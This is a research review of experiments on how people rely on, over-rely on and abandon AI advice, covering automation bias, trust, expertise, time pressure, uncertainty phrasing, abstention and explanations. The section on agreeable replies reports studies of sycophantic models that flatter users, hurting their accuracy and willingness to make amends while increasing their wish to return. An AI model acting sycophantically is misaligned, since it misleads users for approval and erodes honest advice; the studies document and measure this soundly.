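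Continued use also did not require gains in agency. A semiconductor worker in Singapore used AI often, though only to look things up, and said it made no difference to his sense of control over his life. He may have kept using it just because it was useful, and the same may be true of some other participants.

The interviews by Beacock and colleagues give good reason not to predict abandonment from trust ratings alone. Their conclusion that traditional theories of trust can't explain how people use conversational AI goes further than the evidence, because Lee and See's theory already allows for people relying on systems they do not much trust.

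### Why learners say they intend to stop

Researchers can use surveys to ask people why they might quit. In *Examining discontinuance of AI-mediated informal digital learning of English*, Du and He (2026) surveyed 746 Chinese university students who had used AI tools to learn English outside class. This use is voluntary, so students can stop without telling a teacher. The students rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and their average intention to stop was 2.87, slightly below the midpoint.

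Frustration and dissatisfaction each predicted a stronger intention to stop using the tools. Among equally dissatisfied students, those whose frustration was one standard deviation higher had an intention score 0.36 standard deviations higher. The corresponding figure for dissatisfaction was 0.31. Students tended to be more dissatisfied if the tools had fallen short of their expectations, and more frustrated if they found the tools hard to use. Worries about inaccuracy, privacy and harm to their learning were more weakly linked to both feelings.

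The survey can't support Du and He's emphasis on frustration as the stronger effect. The difference of 0.05 is smaller than its standard error, which is about 0.07 if the two estimates are independent. The two scales also share one of their three statements, about feeling frustrated when AI tools fail to support learning effectively.

The measure of intention averages students' ratings of three statements, about stopping, reducing use and avoiding AI tools in future. A student who gives 5 to reducing use and 2 to each of the others scores 3, the same as a student who is neutral about all three, even though the first may plan to use AI half as often and the second may have no plan. Researchers who want to study abandonment should report the statement about stopping separately.

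Du and He acknowledge that a survey at one point in time can't establish causes and that intention is not the same as behaviour. Students may keep using AI despite being frustrated because homework is due the next day, or stop despite being satisfied because they have passed an English exam. Similarly, former users of AI scribes who said they meant to use one again may not do so. With participants' permission, researchers can link each person's answers to several months of usage records to check how many of those who intended to stop did so, and how many others stopped.

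## How reliance and abandonment vary across users and tasks

Some people follow AI advice more readily than others, and the same person may check one kind of answer but accept another without checking it. Employers want to know which staff and tasks carry the most risk. However, a common way of comparing groups can suggest differences that the data don't support.

### Comparing groups

In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents 15 fictional breast-imaging reports. Each report came with an AI estimate of cancer risk, which either matched expert opinion or was deliberately wrong. Residents rated how suspicious the findings were and recommended what to do next. Ten were juniors, and ten were seniors who had completed a breast-imaging rotation.

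| | Correct with right estimate | Correct with wrong estimate | p-value of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating, juniors | 57.3% | 38.7% | 0.049 |
| Rating, seniors | 88.0% | 85.3% | 0.695 |
| Recommendation, juniors | 77.3% | 45.3% | 0.006 |
| Recommendation, seniors | 90.7% | 89.3% | 0.733 |

On both tasks, wrong estimates significantly lowered accuracy among juniors but not among seniors. As in the hotel-review experiment, that contrast alone doesn't prove that the groups differ, so the drops in accuracy must be compared directly. For ratings, the drops differ by 16 percentage points, which is only about 1.6 times the standard error if all decisions are independent. For recommendations, they differ by about 31 points, or 3.4 times the standard error. The study therefore gives good evidence that training mattered for recommendations and weak evidence that it mattered for ratings.

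Dusunceli Atman and colleagues found that the odds of a senior matching the AI's wrong estimate were about a tenth of the odds for a junior. But juniors also made more mistakes than seniors when the estimate was right, and nobody worked without an estimate, so some of the juniors' matches may be errors they would have made alone.

### Expertise

*Augmentation or erosion?* recounts a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which wrong suggestions cut accuracy by about 60 percentage points among inexperienced radiologists and 37 among very experienced ones. The two groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would have missed the difference.

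Even the smaller fall is very large. With 27 radiologists divided into three levels of experience, the size of the benefit is also uncertain.

Another small study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, found a similar gradient by experience. Nine readers assessed brain scans with and without AI marks. On scans where the AI had flagged harmless features, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 among the very experienced. If the nine were evenly divided, each level had three readers, so one unusually suggestible or stubborn person could account for much of the pattern.

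Experience also combines several factors. A senior doctor usually knows more than a junior one, is more confident, and has seen more software fail. Researchers need to measure these factors separately to learn which one protects people.

### Skill, confidence and trust

Actual skill is how often someone is right on similar problems without the AI, and self-rated skill is how often they think they are. Both differ from general trust in AI. A skilled person can spot the AI's wrong answers, but someone who only feels skilled may reject its right answers as well as its wrong ones.

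In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge whether pictured aircraft were friendly or hostile. Participants then saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. Before the main task, they did five practice rounds with feedback, and the researchers used the number they got right as a measure of self-confidence. When the advice came from an AI, people who got no practice answers right switched in over 25% of rounds, compared with 18% of rounds for people who got all five right.

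This measure combines skill, belief and luck. The average practice score was 2.65 out of 5, and guessing would give 2.5. The scores were spread only slightly wider than guessing would produce, so roughly four-fifths of the variation may be luck. Someone who guessed well and then read that every answer was correct could have gained confidence without any skill.

The same survey combined knowledge, familiarity and experience of AI into an index. The predicted chance of switching answers was 20% at the bottom of the index, 25% in the middle and 16% at the top. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI are the most prone to automation bias. But the recommendations were randomly right or wrong, and the survey counted switches towards both. The percentages therefore measure willingness to change an answer, which can be good when the advice is right.

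Confidence can have opposite associations with reliance depending on when researchers measure it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. Experts who were more experienced, or more confident when working alone, relied on the AI less, while those who were more confident when working with the AI relied on it more. The second association may exist because people feel surer after adopting an answer that a computer supports. Researchers who want to treat confidence as a trait should measure it before showing any advice.

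*The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on searching for information with a chatbot, examined responses to right and wrong answers separately. People who trusted chatbots more agreed more with both kinds of answer. Confidence slightly lowered agreement with wrong answers and had no detectable effect on agreement with right ones. If that difference is real, confident people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but the difference needs to be tested directly, as does the one between junior and senior residents.

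### Following a chatbot that people chose to consult

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured trust and reasoning ability alongside behaviour in three experiments with 1,372 people and 9,593 trials. Participants solved seven problems that invite a quick wrong answer. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10.

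Participants with access to a chatbot based on GPT-4o could consult or ignore it on each problem. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

Of the 359 participants in the first experiment, the 121 without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the problems. The 238 with one solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, a gain of about 25 percentage points and a loss of about 14 (15 in the paper's summary). The chatbot group's scores include problems on which participants never opened the chat. This group averaged about 51% across both kinds of problem, so the chatbot slightly improved their results even though it was wrong half the time.

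Shaw and Nave report that when the chatbot was set to be wrong and participants opened it, they followed its answer 79.8% of the time. Participants opened the chatbot on 52.8% of the trials where it was set to be wrong, so they followed its answer on about 42% of all such trials.

Even that 42% overstates how often the chatbot misled people, because many people reach the same wrong answers unaided. If the chatbot affected only those who followed it, the 14-point loss means about a third of them would have been right without it. The rest would have been wrong anyway, though they may have become more confident in their mistake. Average confidence was 77% with access to the chatbot and 65% without.

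Trust in AI was the strongest and most consistent predictor. For each standard deviation of extra trust, the odds of opening the chat were 1.64 times as high, and the odds of following a wrong answer after opening it were 3.47 times as high. Applied together to the average rates, these effects imply that a person one standard deviation above average in trust would follow the wrong answer on about 60% of all trials in which the chatbot was wrong, compared with about 22% for a person one standard deviation below. This calculation somewhat exaggerates the contrast. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) therefore warns organisations that risk is greatest when the keenest users are also the least likely to question the AI.

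However, participants filled in the trust questionnaire after solving the problems. Those who had followed the chatbot without learning of its errors may have rated it as trustworthy because they had followed it.

Two other traits seemed to protect people. In the first experiment, each standard deviation increase in fluid intelligence, which the researchers measured with a two-minute reasoning test, was linked to 0.23 times the odds of following wrong answers. People in that experiment who scored higher on need for cognition (how much a person enjoys effortful thinking) opened the chat less often, but once they had opened it, they were not reliably better at resisting a wrong answer.

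A better measure of people's dependence on a chatbot is how much their accuracy differs between when it is right and when it is wrong. Their accuracy when it is wrong is a weaker measure, because people who reason well solve more problems with or without a chatbot. In Shaw and Nave's data from all three experiments, the difference was smaller among people with higher fluid intelligence and, less clearly, among those with higher need for cognition (p = 0.032). It was much larger among people who trusted AI more.

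### Cadets and the public

*What is Human in Judgment?* used the aircraft task to compare 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 participants from Horowitz and Kahn's study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to compare an aircraft's wings and tail with a guide. The error analysis covers only the easier rounds, in which all the distinguishing features were visible enough to check.

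Members of the public switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 143 of 1,592 rounds (9.0%), and cadets did so in 20 of 516 (3.9%). Those denominators appear to include every easy round with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. In rounds with wrong advice, the rates were 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for cadets after adjusting for differences between the samples.

In both groups, the paper counts people as rejecting right advice in about 45% of rounds, far more often than accepting wrong advice. But that count probably includes people whose first answer already matched the AI's, who had no need to switch. If half the recommendations were right, the public saw about 796 right ones and did not switch after 718 of them, or 90%. It is therefore unknown how often people rejected advice they needed.

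The finding that cadets accepted wrong advice less often is better established, but its cause is unclear. The paper suggests military education and training in AI as explanations. But the cadets also volunteered through a course, all attended one American academy, and took part in 2025, three years after the public and after chatbots had become widespread. In the practice rounds, cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%, barely better than guessing. Some members of the public may not have been trying hard. The analysis adjusted for practice scores, trust and knowledge of AI, but five practice rounds measure skill poorly and don't measure effort.

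Cadets also seem to have paid more attention to the description of the adviser. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when it said the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when it said testing was still under way. The public's rates were 11.7% and 11.4%. If the rounds are independent, the cadets' gap exceeds the public's by about 2.7 standard errors, so the difference passes the direct test.

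### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

Participants apparently followed wrong advice four times in five in Shaw and Nave's first experiment and less than one time in five in the aircraft task, but the two rates measure different things. The first excludes trials on which people ignored the chatbot, and counts people who would have made the same mistake alone. The second covers everyone who saw wrong advice, but counts only those who changed their answer.

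Counting right answers gained and lost makes the experiments more comparable. The figures for the aircraft task are estimates that assume half the recommendations were right and that nobody changed an answer that matched the AI's.

| | Gained when the AI was right | Lost when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | 25 points | 14 points |
| Aircraft task, public | about 10 points | about 18 points |
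| Aircraft task, cadets | about 11 points | about 8 points |

Wrong advice did about as much damage in both experiments, but right advice helped less in the aircraft task. This could be because participants were reluctant to take advice or because their first answers were already right.

Several differences between the experiments could still matter, and researchers have tested two of them on other tasks. One is whether people answer before seeing the AI's advice. Answering first did not make people better at recognising errors in the re-arrest experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, and people who answer first can still be persuaded. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 two-option questions on science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with a language model that argued for an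 assigned answer. A model with a record of arguing for wrong answers still persuaded people 48% of the time when they received no feedback.

The form of the advice also differed. The aircraft task used one-line recommendations, while Shaw and Nave's chatbot explained its answers and replied to questions. This is the best-supported explanation for any real difference in how much people relied on the AI. Jones and colleagues randomly assigned some participants to a conversation and others to a one-line hint naming an answer, and the conversations were substantially more persuasive.

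Neither experiment tested the effect of letting people choose whether to consult the AI. People who open a chat may be less sure of their own answer or more trusting than people who receive advice automatically. Researchers could test this by letting half the participants choose and showing the other half the same advice on every problem. The effect of the task is also untested. Shaw and Nave's chatbot repeated an error that already felt right, whereas a wrong label on an aircraft contradicts what a careful observer can see.

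### Difficulty and the cost of checking

Reliance varies with whether a task is hard for the person, the AI or both. Raees and Papangelis report that people who lack expertise tend to rely on AI more heavily, and inappropriately, as a task becomes more complex. In *The Decision to Verify*, people who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot agreed with it less, even when it was right.

In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people who received AI advice switched answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. This is weak evidence about difficulty, because those rounds also hid more of the aircraft and allowed less time. They also always came after the easier ones, so tiredness or practice could have contributed.

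Difficulty matters partly because it affects how much work it takes to check an answer. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh this effort against the benefit of being right. A simple version of their argument is that checking is worthwhile when

chance the AI is wrong × chance that checking reveals the error × cost of accepting the error > cost of checking

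Suppose an AI is wrong on 20% of questions, checking reveals half of its errors, and accepting an error costs 50 pence. Checking is then worth 0.2 × 0.5 × 50 = 5 pence on average, so it makes sense to make a check that costs 3 pence of effort but not one that costs 8. If the AI's error rate falls to 2%, checking is worth only half a penny, so neither check is worthwhile and the remaining errors go through unchecked. This fits a review by Lyell and Coiera (cited in *What is Human in Judgment?*), which found that people made more automation bias errors when a system was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

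Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments, in which 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. The researchers varied the difficulty of the maze, how hard the AI's explanation was to understand, and the payment for a right answer. In easy mazes, people accepted the AI's wrong answers equally often with and without an explanation. In harder mazes, where an explanation saved more work, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they had an explanation. This reduction was also larger when the explanation was easier to understand.

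These results support the idea that people respond to how much effort checking takes, because the researchers varied that effort directly. But mazes are unusual because anyone who follows the path can see whether it reaches the exit. Someone may find an explanation of a medical diagnosis easy to read and still be unable to tell whether the diagnosis is right.

Making an answer easy to check is also not enough to make people check it. In the bat-and-ball problem, it takes a few seconds to see that a ball at 10 cents and a bat at $1.10 add up to $1.20, not the $1.10 the problem specifies. Yet participants who consulted a chatbot that gave wrong answers to problems of this kind usually followed it. People have little reason to suspect an error when an answer matches their first instinct.

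Sometimes people can't check an AI's answer when they have to decide. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) argues that this is common in decision support, while chatbot users can often look up a fact or ask again. By the formula above, a check that can't reveal an error has no value, so higher stakes would give people no reason to make it. The West Point researchers left out the harder aircraft rounds because one identifying feature was completely hidden, so following wrong advice was not necessarily a failure of judgement.

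### Time pressure

Shaw and Nave randomly gave 228 of the 485 participants in their second experiment a limit of 30 seconds per problem. On problems without the chatbot, accuracy was 32.6% with the limit and 46.9% without it. The limit barely changed how often participants followed the chatbot when they opened it and its answer was wrong (72.3% of trials with the limit and 74.6% without it). With the limit, they followed right answers less often (67.4% compared with 80.3%), perhaps because some ran out of time, which counted as a wrong answer.

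The analysis of all three experiments, however, linked time pressure to 3.19 times the odds of following a wrong answer rather than successfully correcting it, compared with no time pressure (p = 0.044). Successful corrections fell by about 12 percentage points, to 6.2% of trials in which people opened the chatbot and its answer was wrong. More people also resisted the chatbot's answer but still answered incorrectly. Time pressure therefore seems to have made people's attempts at correction fail more than it increased how often they accepted wrong answers.

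In the pathology experiment, the experts assessed half of the images under a time limit. Under the limit, their estimates moved further towards the AI's, and wrong advice led to larger errors. Rosbach and colleagues found no increase in how often wrong advice overturned a correct estimate. The rate was about 7%, but if that is a share of all 560 estimates made with the AI, there were only about 20 such cases in each half, too few to rule out a moderate increase.

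The kind of time limit may explain why results differ. The pathologists received the AI's estimate automatically, so following it saved time. Shaw and Nave's participants had to open a chat and read a reply, which used up part of their 30 seconds. The four-hour and one-hour limits in the programming study by Padmakumar and colleagues covered a whole project, so participants could spend any time the AI saved on other work. A shorter limit should increase reliance most when following the AI is quicker than working alone, but these studies differ in too many other ways to test this.

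### Payment and feedback

In the fourth maze experiment, Vasconcelos and colleagues varied only the payment for a right answer, and people accepted fewer wrong answers when the payment was higher. This supports the view that stakes affect reliance, at least when the stakes are small sums of money and people can check the answer. In Holstein and colleagues' photograph experiment, a bonus for working alone reduced acceptance of the AI's answers but barely changed accuracy, so the effect of a payment depends on which behaviour it rewards.

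Shaw and Nave's third experiment combined payment with feedback. Of 450 participants, 238 received $0.20 and a lottery entry for each question they got right, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They followed 57.7% of the AI's wrong answers that they consulted, compared with 80.0% among the other participants. They also followed slightly more of its right answers (92.2% compared with 87.6%), so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones rather than just more suspicious of all of them.

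| Problems solved | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Chatbot right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Chatbot wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

Much of the improvement came from people solving problems better in general. When the chatbot was wrong, participants still did worse than on problems without it, by 12 points in the ordinary group and 19 points in the group with payment and feedback. The difference between those losses could be due to chance, but there is no sign that payment and feedback reduced the harm from wrong answers relative to what people could do alone.

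That experiment can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of the feedback. Jones and colleagues isolated feedback in one experiment by randomising it separately from the model's record and the form of its advice. Across their experiments, people who received feedback followed models with a good record 67% of the time and models with a bad record 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers found no evidence that people relied more on the better models. The questions were hard to judge, as students in an earlier test had got only 47% right, when guessing would give 50%. Without feedback, people who could not judge the answers themselves had no way to tell which model was reliable.

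### Who abandons AI

There is much less evidence on who stops using AI than on who follows its mistakes. In most of the experiments above, the advice appeared automatically or the conversations were compulsory, so participants could not stop consulting the AI. Surveys of former users, such as the one of British general practitioners, cover why people stopped but not who is most likely to stop after an error. The diagram experiment's exploratory result about people who rarely follow AI news is an exception, but it needs confirmation.

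Shaw and Nave's closest evidence on abandonment comes from participants they call Independents, who opened the chatbot once or never. In the second experiment, 170 of the 485 participants were Independents. They trusted AI less than the other participants (3.45 compared with 4.44 on the questionnaire) and had a slightly higher need for cognition, but did not differ in fluid intelligence. The group includes both people who never opened the chatbot and people who may have abandoned it after one try.

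The comparison also overstates how certain the differences are. The published tests appear to count each participant several times, because they have more than 2,200 degrees of freedom when they should have fewer than the number of participants. In an analysis of how much people used the chatbot, the link with trust remained strong, but the link with need for cognition was no longer significant (p = 0.101).

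Avoiding the chatbot did not hurt Independents' performance on average. Without a time limit, they solved 51.5% of the problems. People who used the chatbot at least twice solved 80.0% when it was right and 20.4% when it was wrong, an average of about 50%. If the chatbot had been more accurate, avoiding it to the same extent would have been under-reliance.

Differences across users and tasks are hard to measure, in large part because detecting them takes many participants. The trial of a first error outlined earlier needs about 650 people in total. It would need about four times as many, or 2,600, to detect that the error's effect on abandonment is eight percentage points larger among novices than among experts.

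## Testing whether a change in the AI or its interface helps

A change that leads people to reject more of an AI's wrong answers can also lead them to reject more of its right ones, or to stop using it. A trial of such a change therefore has to report both how often people accept wrong answers and how often they reject right ones. It should also report how well they finally do on the task, how long they take and whether they keep using the tool.

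### Why one error rate is not enough

In the 200-decision example, people disagreed with the AI 70 times and adopted 60% of its right advice and 60% of its wrong advice. Suppose a general warning that AI makes mistakes halves both rates, while a cue that appears mainly beside wrong advice halves only the rate for wrong advice.

| | No remedy | General warning | Targeted cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted wrong advice | 12 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
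| Adopted right advice | 30 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Right in the end, all decisions | 147 of 200 | 138 of 200 | 153 of 200 |

The warning led people to give nine fewer right answers, while the cue led them to give six more. If a trial reported only the first row, the two remedies would look equally good.

Accuracy alone can also mislead. If the AI had been wrong in 50 of the 70 disagreements instead of 20, the same warning would have led to nine more right answers, even though it still wouldn't have helped people tell which advice to reject.

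Researchers also need to decide in advance how large a drop in acceptance of correct outputs they would tolerate, because failing to detect a drop does not rule one out. If each group sees 200 correct outputs and accepts 80% of them, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in acceptance rates runs from about −8 to +8 percentage points, even if all the responses are independent.

### Expressing uncertainty

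The wording of an answer can strongly affect whether people accept it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers that began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, compared with 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". The published rates are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so smaller differences, such as the one between "I am sure it's" (84%) and "I'm sure it's" (88%), mean little.

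In 2024, Kim and colleagues tested whether such phrases reduce over-reliance. They gave 404 people in the United States eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers from an AI, Microsoft's Copilot, which were right on four questions and wrong on four. For two of those groups, half of the answers began by expressing uncertainty, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or impersonally ("There is uncertainty, but...").

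| | Agreed with the AI | Final answer right | Minutes per question | Willingness to use the AI (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 1.57 | – |
| AI without uncertainty | 80.9% | 63.9% | 2.13 | 3.25 |
| First-person uncertainty | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.10 | 2.91 |
| Impersonal uncertainty | 77.6% | 67.9% | 2.03 | 3.36 |

When the AI expressed uncertainty in the first person, people agreed with it significantly less and were more accurate than when it expressed none. Impersonal expressions of uncertainty did not significantly change agreement or accuracy. Even with first-person uncertainty, people were no more accurate than those who had no AI.

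People without AI were right about three-quarters of the time and the AI only half the time, so almost anything that reduced reliance would have raised accuracy. An exploratory analysis compared AI answers that expressed uncertainty with those that didn't, within each group. First-person uncertainty lowered acceptance of wrong answers by about 8 points (from 56.4% to 48.0%) and of right answers by 3 (from 92.2% to 89.2%). Impersonal uncertainty lowered acceptance of wrong answers by about 15 points and of right answers by about 12, which is close to the similar drop in both that a general warning would produce.

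The researchers placed the phrases at random, so the phrases contained no information about which answers were wrong, and people could benefit only by becoming more careful. People reported searching the internet for 34% of answers with first-person uncertainty, compared with 23% of answers without it, which may be why they lost few right answers. A model that expressed doubt mainly when it was wrong could do better, but a trial would have to test that separately.

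Having the AI express uncertainty in the first person also made people less willing to use it. That was reasonable because the AI was wrong half the time, but the same reluctance could become under-reliance if the AI were more accurate.

### Agreeable replies

Some models tell users they are right instead of expressing doubt. This is a form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices used a language model to help them debug machine-learning programs. Those with a highly sycophantic model over-relied on it and performed poorly, and most participants said they had not noticed the sycophancy.

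Sycophancy can also distort the measures of reliance. If the model in an answer-first trial has seen the person's answer, it may repeat that answer. The trial will then record few disagreements and little switching, even though the person has lost a chance to be corrected. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) warns that students may defer to AI feedback without recognising that it depends on their own earlier responses. Researchers can check for this by asking the model the same question without showing it the person's answer.

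*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agreeable replies make people want to use the AI again. In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute where online commenters had judged them to be in the wrong. They then read an AI reply that either took their side or agreed with the commenters. In another, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers gave the model hidden instructions to treat each person's behaviour either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable and unjustified.

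In both experiments, people who received sycophantic replies rated themselves 13% more likely to use the model again for similar questions. They also rated the replies as 9% better and trusted the model more. But they were more convinced that they had been in the right (by 62% in the first experiment and 25% in the second) and less willing to apologise or make amends (by 28% and 10%). Participants were about equally likely to describe either model as objective or fair, so asking users for their opinion would not have revealed the problem.

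The experiments compared an AI that supported people with one that opposed them, and no group received a balanced reply. The 13% gap could mean that agreement attracts people, that criticism puts them off, or both. It also reflects only what people said they would do, since nobody recorded whether they came back. In the first experiment, the sycophantic advice can be judged wrong by the commenters' verdict, but the second had no such standard, and some of its participants may have been in the right.

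The first experiment varied warmth separately from agreement by writing each reply in either a machine-like or a friendly style. Friendliness did not change people's judgement of who was right. If the analysis used the machine-like style as its baseline, the published coefficients imply that sycophancy raised the intention to return by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale with machine-like replies, but by only about 0.3 with friendly ones. Friendliness may weaken the effect by making criticism easier to take or by making flattery sound insincere. The first explanation has some support, because friendliness raised ratings of the model's moral character when it disagreed with the user. But the confidence interval for the difference between the two effects only just excludes zero, so a new trial should test it before designers rely on it.

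### Withholding advice

An AI can also decline to advise on some decisions. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects people's response to the advice they do receive. The researchers recruited 600 people online and analysed the 455 who passed checks of their attention and their understanding of the instructions.

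Each participant made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or planning for retirement. Every decision had four or five options, two good and the rest clearly worse. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's message and could then change their choice. They never learned whether they or the AI had been right.

The control group received advice on all eight decisions. The other group read that the AI would give advice only when it was likely to help. In fact, the researchers withheld advice on two decisions chosen at random from the third to the sixth, and showed "No advice available" instead. On the last two decisions, both groups received advice under the same rules. The AI always recommended a good option that the participant had not chosen, and acceptance meant switching to it.

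The researchers classed the 115 participants who had rated their own financial skill highest as experts.

| | Advice on every decision | Advice withheld on two | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts | 38.2% accepted | 53.3% accepted | +15.1 points |
| Others | 73.4% accepted | 68.1% accepted | −5.3 points |

The two changes differ significantly (p = 0.027, or 0.016 after adjusting for factors such as confidence and response time). Each change is less certain on its own. The fall among non-experts could easily be due to chance, and the rise among experts is about 1.8 times its standard error before adjustment. Because there were about three times as many non-experts as experts, the average change across all participants was close to zero. A company that tested this feature on a mixed group of users and looked only at the average would conclude that it had no effect.

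The effect depended on how skilled participants thought they were. The researchers found no sign that it also depended on how often participants' first choices were good.

#### Experts' declining acceptance

Wolczynski and colleagues argue that withholding advice kept experts from becoming less receptive to it, rather than making them more receptive than they had been at the start. They looked at decisions on which an expert's first choice was poor. Before any advice was withheld, experts accepted the AI's correction at similar rates, 60.6% in the group that would later have advice withheld and 56.7% in the control group. Afterwards, the rates were 67.2% and 41.4% respectively.

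The later 26-point gap is significant (p = 0.013), but the evidence for a decline is weaker. The control group's decline has a p-value of 0.082, and the difference between the two groups' trends is only about 1.5 times its standard error. The whole analysis covers 182 decisions.

The control group also differed in that, on two decisions between the third and the sixth, its members were advised to switch to the other good option even if they had already chosen a good one. Some experts may have become less receptive because the AI kept contradicting sound choices, not because it advised too often. Wolczynski and colleagues found no link between how many disagreements control-group experts had experienced and how often they later accepted advice, but with so few experts, this does not rule out the explanation. A third group that received advice on every decision, but only confirmation when its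 choice was good, would test it directly.

#### The role of cognitive burden

The proposed explanation is cognitive burden, the mental effort of repeatedly comparing the AI's recommendation with one's own judgement. Confident people may tire of making this comparison and begin to dismiss advice. People who feel unsure may find the decision itself tiring, so they don't benefit when advice is missing.

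Participants rated their burden from 1 to 5 after the last decision. Withholding advice lowered the average rating among experts from 2.64 to 2.14 and left it at 2.81 among the others. People who reported a higher burden also accepted less advice. This pattern fits the explanation, but in a statistical analysis, lower burden accounted for only 2.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 6.2) of the experts' total increase in acceptance of about 15 points.

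In the same analysis, withholding advice had almost no remaining effect once burden was accounted for. This doesn't show that burden explains everything, because the estimate combined experts and non-experts. Withholding advice had opposite effects on the two groups, and these nearly cancelled out, so the combined estimate would be close to zero even if burden explained very little.

The design also does not establish that lower burden caused any of the acceptance. The researchers randomised whether advice was withheld but did not randomise burden, which participants rated after making all their decisions. Disagreeing with the AI's last two recommendations might itself have made the task more tiring. Wolczynski and colleagues therefore describe their evidence as consistent with the explanation, not as proof of it. A stronger test would keep the number of recommendations the same and randomly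 vary how much effort each one takes to read.

#### What the experiment leaves out

In an exploratory analysis, withholding advice raised experts' final accuracy relative to that of non-experts (p = 0.036). But the AI's advice was always good, so accepting more of it could only improve accuracy. The experiment therefore measured under-reliance and could not measure over-reliance. Experts who accept more good advice may also accept more bad advice.

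The accuracy result also covers only the last two decisions. When the AI gave no advice, participants who chose poorly received no correction. In practice, a developer would try to withhold mainly unreliable advice, which would reduce the number of lost corrections and prevent some errors. A trial of such a system should count every decision, including those without advice, and compare the errors avoided with the corrections lost.

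### Explanations and enforced pauses

Explanations reduce over-reliance in some cases but not others. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, explanations reduced over-reliance when they made a difficult answer easier to check. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) point out that studies of language models in diagnosis have mostly assessed whether the models are right and neglected how the models' explanations influence physicians.

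One reason for the mixed record may be that the same explanation helps a sceptical user and misleads a trusting one. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested help that depends on how much the user trusts the AI at that moment. Participants answered two-option science questions or, if they were doctors, diagnosed patients from written symptoms. For each of 30 problems, they gave a first answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and then gave a final answer. After each problem they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The simulated AI was right 71% of the time, or 64% in a version that overstated its confidence.

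Doctors' trust in the AI predicted whether they then accepted its diagnoses. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses that contradicted their own, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

The researchers then tried two kinds of explanation. When trust was below 5, the AI gave reasons for its answer. When trust was above 8, it gave a counter-explanation, with one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong. The supporting explanations reduced under-reliance by 13% to 31% and raised final accuracy by 10% to 19% when trust was low. The counter-explanations reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23% and raised accuracy by 8% to 20% when trust was high. Showing explanations on every problem worked less well, and constant supporting explanations lowered the doctors'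 accuracy.

A further experiment used a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, as the AI. In it, 60 people answered the science questions with either ordinary help or both kinds of adaptive explanation.

| | Ordinary help | Adaptive help |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected right advice when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Accepted wrong advice when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Final accuracy when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

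All of these figures come from disagreements between the person and the AI.

These results are promising but come from small groups (30 people per condition on the science questions and 20 doctors), and the main comparisons are flawed because they cover only moments when trust was low or high, and the help people had already received could influence their trust. If supporting explanations restore trust in people who lost it after one unlucky error, the remaining low-trust moments will involve a different mix of people than in the control group. Comparing all disagreements avoids this problem. Adaptive help usually did better in that comparison too, but the researchers did not test those differences for significance. Randomly deciding whether to show an explanation each time someone's trust is low would also avoid the problem.

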